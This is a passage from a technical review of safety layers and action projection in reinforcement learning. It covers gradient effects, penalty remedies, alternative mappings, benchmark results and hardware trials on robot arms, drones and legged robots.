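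The program must therefore store the proposal, even though the machine never carried it out. Evaluating the density at the executed action instead is an easy mistake. In the setpoint example, evaluating it at the proposal gives a gradient of −0.47 with respect to the mean, which lowers the setpoint. Evaluating it at the executed action gives only −0.19, even if the critic is exactly right. If the critic rates the state just 0.2 too high, this incorrect gradient becomes slightly positive and makes the proposals warmer. The same critic error has no effect on the correct estimate, because it cancels out over the draws.

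### When the arrangements give identical updates

For A2C, the choice between the two arrangements makes no difference at all. Its critic values only states, and Markgraf and colleagues consider the usual way of estimating an advantage from such a critic:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\kappa)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $\kappa$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Only rewards and states appear in this formula, and they are the same whether the program records the proposal or the corrected action. The other factor in the gradient is the density of the proposal, in safe-environment training as a matter of course and in safe-policy training because of the result by Gros and colleagues. If both versions start with the same weights, settings and random draws, they therefore make identical updates at every step.

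Deterministic methods such as DDPG and TD3 don't have this property, because their critics take an action as input. The two arrangements train different critics and can produce different policies, even though the best possible return is the same. The analysis doesn't cover PPO or soft actor-critic, because both modify the basic policy gradient.

Aliasing still affects A2C even when the updates are identical, because every proposal above 22 °C has the same expected advantage. But the policy can still learn if some draws fall inside the safe range, since those draws earn a higher reward and become more likely. This is why the gradient was −0.47 at a mean of 23 °C, where a deterministic policy's gradient would be zero. If the mean moves too far above the safe range, this learning signal nearly disappears. At 26 °C, only about one draw in 32,000 would land inside the range, and the gradient would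 shrink to about −0.0001.

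## Which training remedies work, and what do they cost?

Suppose a deterministic policy proposes supply air at 25 °C, the safety layer lowers it to 22 °C, and the best temperature for the hall is 20 °C. If the policy proposes slightly cooler air, the hall still receives air at 22 °C, so the policy gets little training signal. Researchers have tried to restore this signal by penalising the correction, updating the policy without the projection's derivative, and replacing the projection with a different mapping.

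### Penalising the correction

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervenes, usually the squared length of the correction times a weight $w$:

$$r_{\text{pen}} = r - w\,\lVert a - a_{\text{safe}}\rVert_2^2$$

The formula resembles reward shaping, but the layer already prevents the violations, so the penalty only has to move the proposals. In the example with two setpoints, the correction from $(2, -0.5)$ to $(1.28, 0.04)$ has a squared length of 0.81. The penalty's gradient with respect to the proposal is $2w(a - a_{\text{safe}})$, so with $w = 1$ it pushes the proposal by $(-1.44, 1.08)$. This push points straight back to the safe action set, the direction in which projection leaves no gradient.

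In safe-environment training, the penalty takes one extra line of code. The critic learns the penalty together with the reward, so the penalty also lowers the value of actions that lead to corrections later. According to Markgraf and colleagues, penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant ones, and a hardware study with quadrotors found the same.

The penalty also helps a stochastic policy that has drifted far outside the safe range. In the one-setpoint example, with a mean proposal of 26 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the gradient was only about −0.0001 without the penalty. A penalty with $w = 1$ makes it about −8.

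Safe-policy training needs a different version. Whatever the critic learns there, its gradient still has to pass through the projection's Jacobian, which removes the part that points inwards. PROF, a method for controlling energy use in buildings, therefore adds the squared distance directly to the quantity that the policy minimises. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *per-sample loss*. For a deterministic policy, the update becomes

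$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\big(J_\Phi\,\nabla_{a_{\text{safe}}} Q(s,a_{\text{safe}}) - 2w\,(a - a_{\text{safe}})\big)\Big]$$

The second term bypasses the Jacobian, but it only considers the correction in the current step. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic* that also takes later corrections into account. This second network has the same architecture as the ordinary critic, but its input is the proposal instead of the corrected action. Training moves its estimate $Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)$ towards

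$$w\,\lVert a - a_{\text{safe}}\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,Q_{\text{pen}}(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next proposal, before projection. The policy then follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\big(J_\Phi\,\nabla_{a_{\text{safe}}} Q(s,a_{\text{safe}}) - \nabla_a Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

OptLayer, the 2017 safety layer for robot arms, had already combined the two kinds of signal more simply, by making one update for the proposed action, with a penalty, and then another for the corrected action.

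### Getting inside the safe action set

All these penalties weaken as the proposal approaches the limit. In the one-setpoint example, the slope of the squared distance is $6w$ at 25 °C, $0.2w$ at 22.1 °C and zero at 22 °C. The per-sample loss calculates this distance exactly, so it can bring the proposal to 22 °C but no further, even though the best setpoint is 20 °C. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrate this with another single-state experiment, in which the action stopped on the boundary of the safe set with the per-sample loss but moved inside the set with the penalty critic.

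The penalty critic probably gets further because a neural network again rounds off the bend at the limit. The quantity it estimates is just as flat there, and future corrections add no slope outside the limit because every proposal above 22 °C leads to the same next state. The same averaging as before gives the penalty a slope of $0.5w$ at 22 °C, which is enough to move the proposal across the limit. Below 22 °C, the projection no longer changes the action, so the ordinary critic's slope of about −4 takes over. The same rounding would let a reward penalty work in safe-environment training, so if this explanation is right, both remedies depend on approximation error in the critic.

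When the best action lies on the boundary, the per-sample loss has no disadvantage, but a penalty can do harm if the policy is stochastic. If the mean proposal is exactly at the 22 °C limit, half the draws exceed it, and the penalty pulls the mean lower with a gradient of about $-0.8w$. The layer would have lowered those draws to 22 °C anyway, so in a plant that runs most cheaply at the limit, the penalty adds the cost of unnecessary cooling.

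### Updating the policy without the Jacobian

*Escaping from Zero Gradient* proposed a method that doesn't differentiate the projection at all. It uses the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, which improves a point within a set by moving it part of the way towards the most promising point of the set. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, set out the steps. For each state in a batch, the program takes the critic's slope at the corrected action and finds the safe action that lies farthest in that direction:

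$$c = \arg\max_{\tilde a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \tilde a^\top\,\nabla_a Q(s,a_{\text{safe}})$$

It uses $c$ to calculate a reference action, with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$a_{\text{ref}} = \Phi\big(s,\; a + \alpha\,(c - a_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

Finally, it changes the policy's weights to reduce the distance between the proposal and $a_{\text{ref}}$.

Suppose again that the policy proposes 25 °C and the safe range is 14 to 22 °C. The critic gives cooler air a higher value, so $c$ is 14 °C. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the program calculates $25 + 0.05\times(14-22) = 24.6$ and projects this to 22 °C, so the policy learns to propose 22 °C. The next reference is then 21.6 °C, in the interior of the safe range. The method can thus move the policy off the boundary without a penalty weight, but it has to solve a projection and a second optimisation problem for every state in every batch.

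### Mappings that preserve the gradient

The correction doesn't have to pick the nearest safe action, because a policy can learn to adjust its proposals to whatever correction follows. *α-projection* leaves safe proposals unchanged and moves an unsafe one towards a chosen point inside the safe action set until it reaches the set. This maps a whole line of proposals to one action, so the gradient vanishes along that line, but only along that line, even at a corner. With the limits $a_1 \le 1$ and $a_2 \le 1$ and the inner point at $(0,0)$, α-projection maps the proposal $(2,3)$ to $(0.67, 1)$, and a change in the proposal can still move the action along the edge $a_2 = 1$. Ordinary projection maps the same proposal to the corner $(1,1)$, where the whole gradient vanishes.

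The *ray mask*, which Walter and colleagues took from work on continuous action masking by Stolz and colleagues (2024), shrinks the full range of actions into the safe one. Let $c_s$ be the centre of the safe action set and $d$ the direction from $c_s$ to the proposal. Along this direction, the proposal lies at a distance $\lambda_a$ from the centre, the edge of the safe set at $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and the edge of the full range at $\lambda_{\text{full}}$. The executed action is

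$$a_{\text{safe}} = c_s + \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_{\text{full}}}\,\lambda_{\text{safe}}\,d$$

The ray mask scales each direction separately, so the two ranges don't need a common midpoint, unlike in the masking formula of Krasowski and colleagues. In the cooling example, the ray mask can therefore use the whole safe range from 14 to 22 °C. However, it changes even proposals that were already safe.

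Walter and colleagues designed a *hyperbolic* version to reduce this side effect. It replaces the fraction $\lambda_a/\lambda_{\text{full}}$ with $\tanh(\lambda_a/\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\tanh(\lambda_{\text{full}}/\lambda_{\text{safe}})$. The table compares the mappings for equipment that can supply air from 14 to 26 °C:

| Proposed supply air | Projection | Ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
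| 25 °C | 22 °C | 21.5 °C | 21.9 °C |
| 20 °C | 20 °C | 19 °C | 19.9 °C |
| 16 °C | 16 °C | 16 °C | 15.6 °C |
| Share of the gradient left at 25 °C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The hyperbolic version stays close to projection but leaves only a weak gradient for proposals far outside the limit. Both ray masks can reach the interior. Kasaura and colleagues propose *radial squashing*, which also uses a hyperbolic tangent but omits the division, so its output approaches the boundary without reaching it.

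### Which action to store

Earlier benchmarks mostly compared recording the program's proposal with recording the corrected action. Krasowski and colleagues tested four options on a simulated quadrotor: recording the proposal, the proposal with a penalty, the corrected action, or both the penalized proposal and the corrected action. They averaged the results over ten random seeds for each of five algorithm variants. Recording the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and it also beat the average of the unprotected policies. Without a penalty, recording the corrected action seemed to help when the layer used projection and hurt when it used action replacement.

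In the same benchmark, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking when none of them used a penalty. This is weaker evidence about masking today, because the benchmark used the restrictive formula with a common midpoint.

Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots with various limits on joint torques and motor power, using ten seeds each. The table shows average rewards for some of the versions based on TD3:

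| Robot and limit | Corrected action | Proposal | Proposal with penalty | Frank–Wolfe | α-projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-joint arm, total squared torque | −4.7 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| Half-cheetah, power | 6,062 | 8,255 | 8,475 | 6,213 | 9,165 |
| Hopper, power and torque | 987 | 3,179 | 3,261 | 1,785 | 3,260 |
| Walker, power | 1,479 | 4,460 | 4,898 | 4,454 | 4,071 |

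The method in the first column differs from safe-policy training, although both train the critic on corrected actions. It leaves out the Jacobian and uses the critic's slope at the raw proposal. Because the critic was never trained on unsafe proposals, its slope there is unreliable, which explains why this method did so badly in these four tasks. In other tasks, it hardly mattered whether the slope was taken at the proposal or the corrected action. With a different limit on the half-cheetah, for instance, the rewards were 9,668 for the corrected action and 9,780 for the proposal.

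The two benchmarks thus give conflicting results on recording corrected actions. One reason may be that Krasowski and colleagues averaged over algorithms that use their critics in different ways. DQN, for example, chooses among discrete actions without using the critic's slope.

No method in the table was best on every task. Frank–Wolfe updates did best among the TD3 versions in most of the arm tasks but fell far behind on the half-cheetah and the hopper. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a stochastic policy and rewards it for varied behaviour, did well in most tasks when it simply recorded proposals. On the half-cheetah with the power limit, it scored 9,448 without a penalty and 9,973 with one. Kasaura and colleagues recommend SAC as a first choice.

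They also concluded that differentiating through the projection has no clear benefit over recording the proposal with a penalty. The comparison was limited because the differentiable layer was too slow to run with the normal batch size on the larger robots, so they reduced the batch to 16 recorded steps for every method. The layer then did slightly better than the penalised baseline on the half-cheetah and much worse on the walker. Their penalty also had no adjustable weight, and it used the size of the violation instead of its square, so the correction doesn't shrink as a proposal nears the limit and could overshoot it.

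### A direct comparison of the penalties

Markgraf and colleagues revisited the question with penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They trained each version seven times on four simulated tasks and tested each trained policy on ten random seeds. One task is to balance a pendulum, and another is to balance a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. In the navigation task, a point robot must reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. In the energy task, which is the closest to datacenter cooling, the policy sets the power of a battery and a heat pump to keep a building near a target temperature at low electricity cost. The indoor temperature must stay between 18 and 24 °C.

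The table gives average returns with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. Each range runs from the return with the best of the four weights to the return with the worst.

| Task | Safe-environment, no remedy | Reward penalty | Safe-policy, no remedy | Per-sample loss | Penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 to −45.5 | −10.5 | −8.1 to −8.8 | −7.5 to −9.6 |
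| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 to −49.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 to −66.9 | −44.3 to −62.5 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 to −48.1 | −51.3 | −26.1 to −28.9 | −31.0 to −42.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 to −23.1 | −26.5 | −13.6 to −21.6 | −12.6 to −14.6 |

Without a remedy, safe-policy training did clearly worse in every task except the pendulum. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to several runs that did not converge, but don't say how many. Safe-environment training had no such failures. Both the per-sample loss and the penalty critic reduced the convergence problems.

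The reward penalty was less reliable here than in the earlier benchmarks, where it had performed very well. It helped with the quadrotor and slightly in navigation, but in the pendulum and energy tasks every penalty weight gave a lower average return than no penalty. With the best weights, at least one of the improved safe-policy versions matched or beat the penalised safe-environment version in every task, according to the study's significance tests.

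The study's main figure favours the remedies because it shows only the best of four weights for each one, while the versions without a remedy had one attempt each. Returns often differ more across weights than between methods. In the energy task, training with the per-sample loss gave a return of −13.6 with a weight of 1 but −21.6 with a weight of 0.1, which is worse than safe-environment training without a remedy. Returns also varied widely between test episodes. In navigation, their standard deviation was about 20 for most versions, so a difference of a few points there means little.

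Markgraf and colleagues attribute the ranking to where the best action lies. In the balancing and energy tasks, it is often inside the safe action set, and the penalty critic did better in those tasks. In navigation, the shortest route passes close to an obstacle, so the best action is usually on the boundary, and the per-sample loss did better. The results fit this explanation, but four tasks are limited evidence. The best weight also depended on the task. The penalty critic needed a high weight to learn stably with the quadrotor but worked best with a low one in navigation.

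With A2C, both arrangements give identical results without a remedy, and the penalty critic has the same effect as a reward penalty. The penalty improved the quadrotor's return from −66.1 to about −50 with every weight. In navigation, it lowered the return from −19.5 to −22.0 with the smallest weight and −56.1 with the largest. A penalty can be expected to do this kind of harm when a stochastic policy needs to stay close to a limit. A2C without a remedy had a higher return in navigation than every version of TD3, so the choice of algorithm mattered more there than the choice of remedy.

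A remedy can greatly improve A2C's return on the pendulum task, which was −177.1 without one. The reward penalty raised it to −24.6 with the best weight but only to −156.4 with the worst. The per-sample loss, applied to the mean of the policy's distribution, gave returns between −8.0 and −7.1 with every weight. For the energy task, the published A2C figures for the per-sample loss match those for TD3 to the last digit, probably because of a copying error.

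### When the slopes come from a simulator

A *differentiable simulator* calculates both the next state and how that state would change with the action, so training can use exact gradients where it would otherwise rely on a critic's estimates. Walter and colleagues tested safety layers with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which uses the simulator's gradients over a short period and a critic only for what comes afterwards. A rounded critic therefore helps less when projection removes the gradient.

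They used a pendulum, a quadrotor and an energy task, with ten seeds each. The returns are on a different scale from those of Markgraf and colleagues:

| Task | No safety layer | Projection | Ray mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −8 (1 run stuck) | −8 (2 runs stuck) | −8 |
| Quadrotor | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Energy | −114,164 (1 run stuck) | −89,167 | −8,793 |

The averages exclude the stuck runs, so the pendulum row doesn't show the main weakness of projection. Because the pendulum has only one action, a correction removes its whole gradient.

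With the per-sample loss added, projection performed as well as training without a layer, though one pendulum run still got stuck. Walter and colleagues suspect that their penalty weight was too small but had no time to test a larger one. The hyperbolic ray mask did worse than projection in the balancing tasks. With the same loss, it gave the best result on the quadrotor, and all its runs converged.

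Another remedy tested was to keep the ray mask but treat its Jacobian as the identity matrix, which passes the simulator's gradient through unchanged. This closed the gap on the quadrotor, but five of the 30 runs across the three tasks got stuck. The shortcut preserves the correct direction only if the best action is safe. If the best action is unsafe, the policy settles where the line from the centre of the safe set to that action crosses the set's boundary, which may not be the best safe action.

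The ray mask's large advantage in the energy task carried over to SAC but not to PPO, the two other algorithms tested. Both treated the layer as part of the environment. SAC reached −1,843 with the ray mask and −150,179 with projection. PPO reached −339,006 with the ray mask and −2,293 with projection, although three of its ten projection runs got stuck. SHAC seems poorly suited to this noisy task, since PPO reached −2,739 without any layer.

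The method used to find the centre of the safe action set also affects the return. Walter and colleagues compared a method that fits a simple shape inside the set with one that needs less computation, which draws a line through the set from the projected action and takes the midpoint. The midpoint method changes only unsafe actions, but it lowered the return from −251 to −432 on the quadrotor and from −8,793 to −79,594 in the energy task. They conclude that a smooth mapping matters more for learning than intervening rarely. The midpoint method may also find a worse centre, which could explain part of the difference. In the pendulum task, where both methods find the exact centre, both returns round to −8.

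### Computing time

Safe-environment training projects one action per step, just before the machine acts. Safe-policy training also projects the actions in every batch it learns from. For a batch of 100 recorded steps, computing the critic's targets takes 100 projections, and updating the policy takes another 100, plus their derivatives.

Markgraf and colleagues compared training times over 10,000 steps with TD3 on one processor. Safe-policy training took 3.6 times as long as safe-environment training in navigation, 6 times as long for the pendulum and 12 times as long for the quadrotor and the energy task. The slowdown was smallest in navigation because the layer only had to find the nearest point in a given set of safe actions. In the other tasks, it had to ensure that every possible next state lay in an invariant set.

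The remedies themselves add almost no training time. A reward penalty left training time unchanged, and safe-policy training with the penalty critic took 3.7 to 12.5 times as long as the safe-environment baseline. Finding a good weight takes longer. In the energy task, trying all four weights with a penalty critic takes about 50 times as long as one run of safe-environment training without a remedy, while trying four weights for a reward penalty takes only 4 times as long. The finished controller is no slower, because it needs one projection per decision and no derivatives in either case.

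Kasaura and colleagues found that α-projection and radial squashing took much less time than a differentiable projection layer. With SAC, they still put the overhead of these mappings at 140–150% compared with recording proposals and adding a penalty. They saved time by storing the centre of each safe action set with the recorded step instead of recomputing it.

In the pendulum task of Walter and colleagues, training with projection took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as training without a safety layer, and training with the ray mask took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long. Most of the ray mask's extra time went into finding the centre and edge of the safe action set. If the designer specifies that set directly, the centre is already known and the ray mask needs to solve only one linear program, which takes much less computation.

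Markgraf and colleagues and Walter and colleagues used cvxpylayers, which is convenient for trying out ideas but not built for speed. Walter and colleagues point to CVXPYgen, which generates a custom C solver for a given problem. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer methods to be faster. These include Πnet, which adds a projection layer to a neural network; FSNet, a network that searches for outputs that satisfy the constraints; and differentiable predictive control, which passes gradients through a multi-step plan. They did not time any of these methods, so their factor of up to 12 describes one software library and may not apply to others. They also mention splitting a large system into parts that a computer can project in parallel.

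### Policies that come to depend on the layer

A policy can achieve a high return without having learned to act safely. In the quadrotor task of Markgraf and colleagues, TD3 with the per-sample loss achieved a return of −49.3 at the largest weight, but the safety layer still corrected it about 193 times per episode. The policy was probably proposing actions just outside the boundary, where a squared penalty is small. With a reward penalty of the same weight, the layer made 46 corrections and the return was −42.8.

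In the energy task, agents trained with the two largest reward-penalty weights required no corrections from the safety layer, compared with about 17 per simulated day without a penalty. But their average return fell from −16.1 to −20.9 or lower. The penalty critic reached a return of up to −12.6 but still required about 12 corrections a day.

A larger penalty sometimes led to more corrections. In navigation, raising the weight of the reward penalty to 2 increased corrections per episode from 84 to 97 with TD3 and from 57 to 100 with A2C. The study doesn't explain these increases.

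Depending on the layer does no harm while the layer works and its model is accurate. If the layer fails or someone switches it off, a policy that has always proposed 25 °C and received 22 °C will overheat the hall. Frequent corrections also keep the system at the edge of the safe action set, where even a small model error can lead to a violation. A cautious designer might therefore accept a lower return for a policy that rarely needs correcting. Markgraf and colleagues tested their policies only with the layer in place, so their intervention counts show how often a policy relied on it but not how badly the policy would do without it.

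## What has action projection achieved on robots?

Policies for real robots usually learn in a simulator, so most hardware trials of safety layers test an already trained policy. These trials can show whether the layer keeps the robot within its limits and whether training with the layer improves a policy's performance. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) also trained a policy on a real robot arm.

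### OptLayer on an industrial arm

Pham and colleagues used a UR5, a six-joint robot arm, with a gripper. The arm had to reach a target point without hitting an obstacle, its surroundings or itself. Ten times a second, the network proposed a change in each joint angle. The layer then solved a quadratic program to find the nearest change that satisfied 36 limits on joint angles, speeds and torques and 20 limits on collisions. A program read the joint limits from the robot's standard description file, but the researchers built the collision shapes by hand.

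A collision limit applies once part of the robot comes within a distance $d_M$ of an obstacle:

$$\dot d \ \ge\ -\xi\,\frac{d-d_m}{d_M-d_m}$$

Here $d$ is the gap, $\dot d$ is its rate of change, $d_m$ is a smaller security distance, and $\xi$ is the highest approach speed allowed at $d_M$. Suppose $\xi$ is 0.5 m/s, $d_M$ is 20 cm and $d_m$ is 5 cm. At a gap of 12.5 cm, the arm may approach at no more than 0.25 m/s, and at less than 5 cm it must back away. The rule works like a control barrier function for the gap.

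Before using the real arm, Pham and colleagues compared four ways of training in simulation. They used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method for stochastic policies that limits how far each update can change the policy:

| Training | Episodes to an average reward of 700 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No layer | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Layer, update from proposals | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
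| Layer, update from corrected actions | Not reached in 7,000 | – |
| Layer, two-step update | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm had no collisions in any version that used the safety layer. Without the layer, the arm learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle reliably.

The two-step update first trains on the proposed actions, subtracting from each reward how far the action exceeded the limits. It then trains on the corrected actions with the original reward.

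Pham and colleagues suspect that training on corrected actions alone failed because these actions were too far from what the policy had proposed. Gros and colleagues later showed that the correct gradient uses the probability of the proposed action, which supports this explanation. The second step of the two-step update also trains on corrected actions, yet this version needed about a third fewer episodes than training on proposals. The gain may have come from the penalty in the first step, but no version used the penalty without the second step, so the two effects can't be separated.

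On the real arm, the policy trained without the layer reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon over. The policy from two-step training, with the layer still in place, went around the balloon. It also followed a target on a toy train, and when someone moved an obstacle towards the arm, the arm moved away. These were demonstrations without trial counts.

Pham and colleagues then trained a new policy from scratch on the arm, with a fixed target and a cake as a fixed obstacle. The arm never touched the cake in six hours of training. Each episode lasted up to 10 seconds, and the arm then replayed its movement in reverse to return to the start. If the replay took as long as the episode, six hours allowed about 1,000 full-length episodes. Pham and colleagues don't report how often the arm reached the target in this run, and they say that learning from scratch may take too long even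 for simple tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a safety layer can protect an arm during random exploration, at least near an obstacle that doesn't move.

### Training a drone with its filter

A policy that never trained with its safety filter can work badly with it. The policy may repeatedly propose an action that breaks a limit and be stopped by the filter each time, so that the commands swing back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied whether training with the filter prevents chattering, using a predictive safety filter on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0.

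The researchers made three changes to training. The filter corrected every action, the reward fell by $\alpha$ times the squared correction, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. For comparison, they also trained policies without the filter, with either no penalty or a constant penalty $\beta$ for each step that broke a limit. All the policies used PPO and ran with the filter in the main tests.

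In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with position limits that cut off the ends of the path. Without the filter or a penalty, 82.8% of training steps broke a limit. With all three changes and $\alpha=1$, 0.22% did. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the slack they had added to the limits. They also tried Dalal and colleagues' one-step safety layer, but it did not converge on their tasks.

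Policies trained with the filter and safe starting states passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long to compute, so training was probably slower overall. Saving steps matters more when each step is already slow. In the more detailed simulator used to prepare for real flights, the filter raised the time per step only from about 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds.

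They trained five policies in that simulator and flew each one five times on the real drone with the filter on. The drone had to fly a figure of eight twice in 15 seconds while staying within 0.95 m of the centre along each horizontal axis. It received 25 commands per second, each setting roll and pitch angles of at most 0.25 radians (about 14°). The table shows the average results. A higher value in the third column means jerkier commands.

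| Training | Return in flight (maximum 375) | Rate of change of commands | Simulated training steps that broke a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237 | 47.7% |
| No filter, violation penalty $\beta=1$ | 311.7 | 144 | 14.3% |
| Filter, correction penalty $\alpha=0.1$ | 314.2 | 235 | 11.9% |
| Filter, correction penalty $\alpha=1$ | 316.1 | 200 | 6.3% |
| Filter, correction penalty $\alpha=10$ | 305.5 | 154 | 2.7% |

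Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that, compared with the policy without a penalty, training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% and reduced the rate of change by up to 35%, though at different values of $\alpha$. The ordinary violation penalty achieved almost as much. With $\alpha=1$, the return was only 1.4% higher than with that penalty, and the commands were 39% jerkier. So in flight, training with the filter had little advantage over a well-chosen penalty. Its clearer benefit was fewer violations during training, which would have mattered most if the drone had trained on hardware.

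Markgraf and colleagues cite this study to support proportional penalties, but the flights aren't a direct comparison of the two kinds of penalty, because the policies with a constant penalty were trained without the filter.

The published flight results don't include a count of limit violations. There were none during testing in simulation, but the filter's guarantee is weaker on the real drone. The largest error in the filter's predictions was 0.127, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues considered errors above 0.052 outliers and didn't design the filter for them, so the guarantee doesn't cover a flight in which one occurs.

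*Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) also reports figure-of-eight flights with a Crazyflie, but with a different trade-off. Training with the filter typically took longer, and policies trained without it and filtered afterwards were more likely to converge. How much filtering hinders training evidently depends on the filter and the task.

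### Adding a filter to a finished walking policy

Legged robots are harder to protect than a drone in open air, because every footstep is an impact that the filter's model may predict badly. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* tested the same method on an arm and a humanoid, each with a policy trained without the filter. At each step, a quadratic program finds the joint accelerations closest to the policy's command that keep joint angles, speeds and torques within limits and prevent the robot's parts from hitting each other.

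The filter eliminated violations on a real Kinova Gen3 arm with seven joints and reduced them from 10.04 to 0.80 per second on a real Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. The H1's policy had already trained with a method that discourages violations by randomly ending episodes in which they occur, but the real robot still exceeded its limits without the filter. The H1 also kept walking longer with the filter when the operator commanded high speeds, because it had fewer of the violations that trigger a shutdown.

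A rate of 0.80 per second is still 48 violations a minute, whereas the filter had none in simulation. The paper explains the difference by errors in the estimated forces on the robot, especially when a foot hits the ground and the estimate lags behind. If these errors change a joint's acceleration by at most $\bar\delta$, the joint can exceed its speed limit by at most

$$\frac{\bar\delta}{\lambda}$$

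where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the barrier condition reduces the permitted acceleration near the limit. For example, an unexpected acceleration of 2 rad/s² with $\lambda=20$ per second allows an excess of 0.1 rad/s. The bound applies only while the quadratic program has a solution.

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) corrected a robot's planned footsteps instead of its joint commands. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, had to cross ground cluttered with small objects without stepping on them. A pretrained policy takes a desired position for each foot and outputs joint targets 50 times a second. About three times a second, a filter checks the planned footsteps by simulating them with a full physics model. If the simulation predicts a collision, the filter samples 512 alternative plans, projects each foot position to a nearby spot clear of the obstacles, and simulates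 the results. It repeats this three times, each time moving the plan towards the alternatives that scored best.

The slower filter doesn't delay the policy, but the robot has moved by the time the filter finishes a plan. In simulation, doubling the rounds of search from three to six reduced violations in the plans from 9.1 to 6.5 per episode. But the search took 639 milliseconds instead of 259, so the number of time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle rose from 28.6 to 45.8. Other contacts happened while a leg was swinging between two safe footholds.

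Shirwatkar and colleagues then ran the filter with a real Go2, connected by cable to an external computer. All the hardware runs succeeded, but the team didn't report how many there were. The method needs the positions and shapes of all obstacles in advance, and it has no safety guarantee.

### A robot against a human opponent

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same filter in training and deployment. Their Go2 robot played a game against a person on a small field, in which the attacker had to reach a line before time ran out and the defender had to stop them. The robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

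They first trained a safety critic and a fallback policy in simulation, against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the game policy, also in simulation, with the resulting filter in place. At each step, the game policy proposes an action, and the filter searches for the closest action that the critic rates as safe. This is much like the search that Dalal and colleagues had rejected as too slow. If the filter finds no safe action, the fallback policy takes over. On the real robot, the policy and filter ran together on a small onboard computer at 50 cycles a second.

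The robot played ten trials in each role. Wu and colleagues also tested four policies that had trained without the filter and played without it:

| Training | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: trials without a violation | Defending: held until time ran out | Defending: trials without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
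| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Penalty with adaptive weight | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The filtered robot had the best task results in both roles, against a person whose tactics were not part of its training. The person also reached higher peak speeds against it than against the other policies. But the filtered robot led the second-best policy by only one or two trials in every column, which could easily be chance. A safety count alone can also mislead, because the policy from constrained policy optimization made ten safe defences while wandering across the field without challenging the attacker.

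These trials can't separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of having one, because none of the other four robots had a filter. Wu and colleagues made that comparison in a simulation of the same attack-and-defence game. The policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and had no violation in 87.9%. The policy trained without the filter, in episodes that ended at a violation, won 68.1%. Adding the filter only at deployment reduced that policy's win rate to 46.0% and left its share of games without a violation at about 69%.

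Adding the filter helped the other three policies more, raising their share of safe games by 8 to 25 percentage points, but two of them also won less often. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter repeatedly interrupts their play. These results are stronger evidence for training with the filter than the drone flights are. That fits the tasks, since the drone followed a fixed path while the Go2 had to outmanoeuvre an opponent near its limits.

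### Removing the filter after training

Once a policy has learned to stay within its limits, an engineer might want to remove the filter to save computing time. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies to run without the filter. During training in simulation, a barrier function corrects the policy's actions, and a reward term penalises proposed actions that break the barrier condition or need a large correction.

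They first tested the idea on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows its success rate over 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | With filter at deployment | Without filter at deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and did worse without it than a policy with no safety training. The reward term prevented most of this dependence. It accounts for nearly all the success without a filter, because training with the filter as well improved the result by less than one percentage point, or about four points with random disturbances. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

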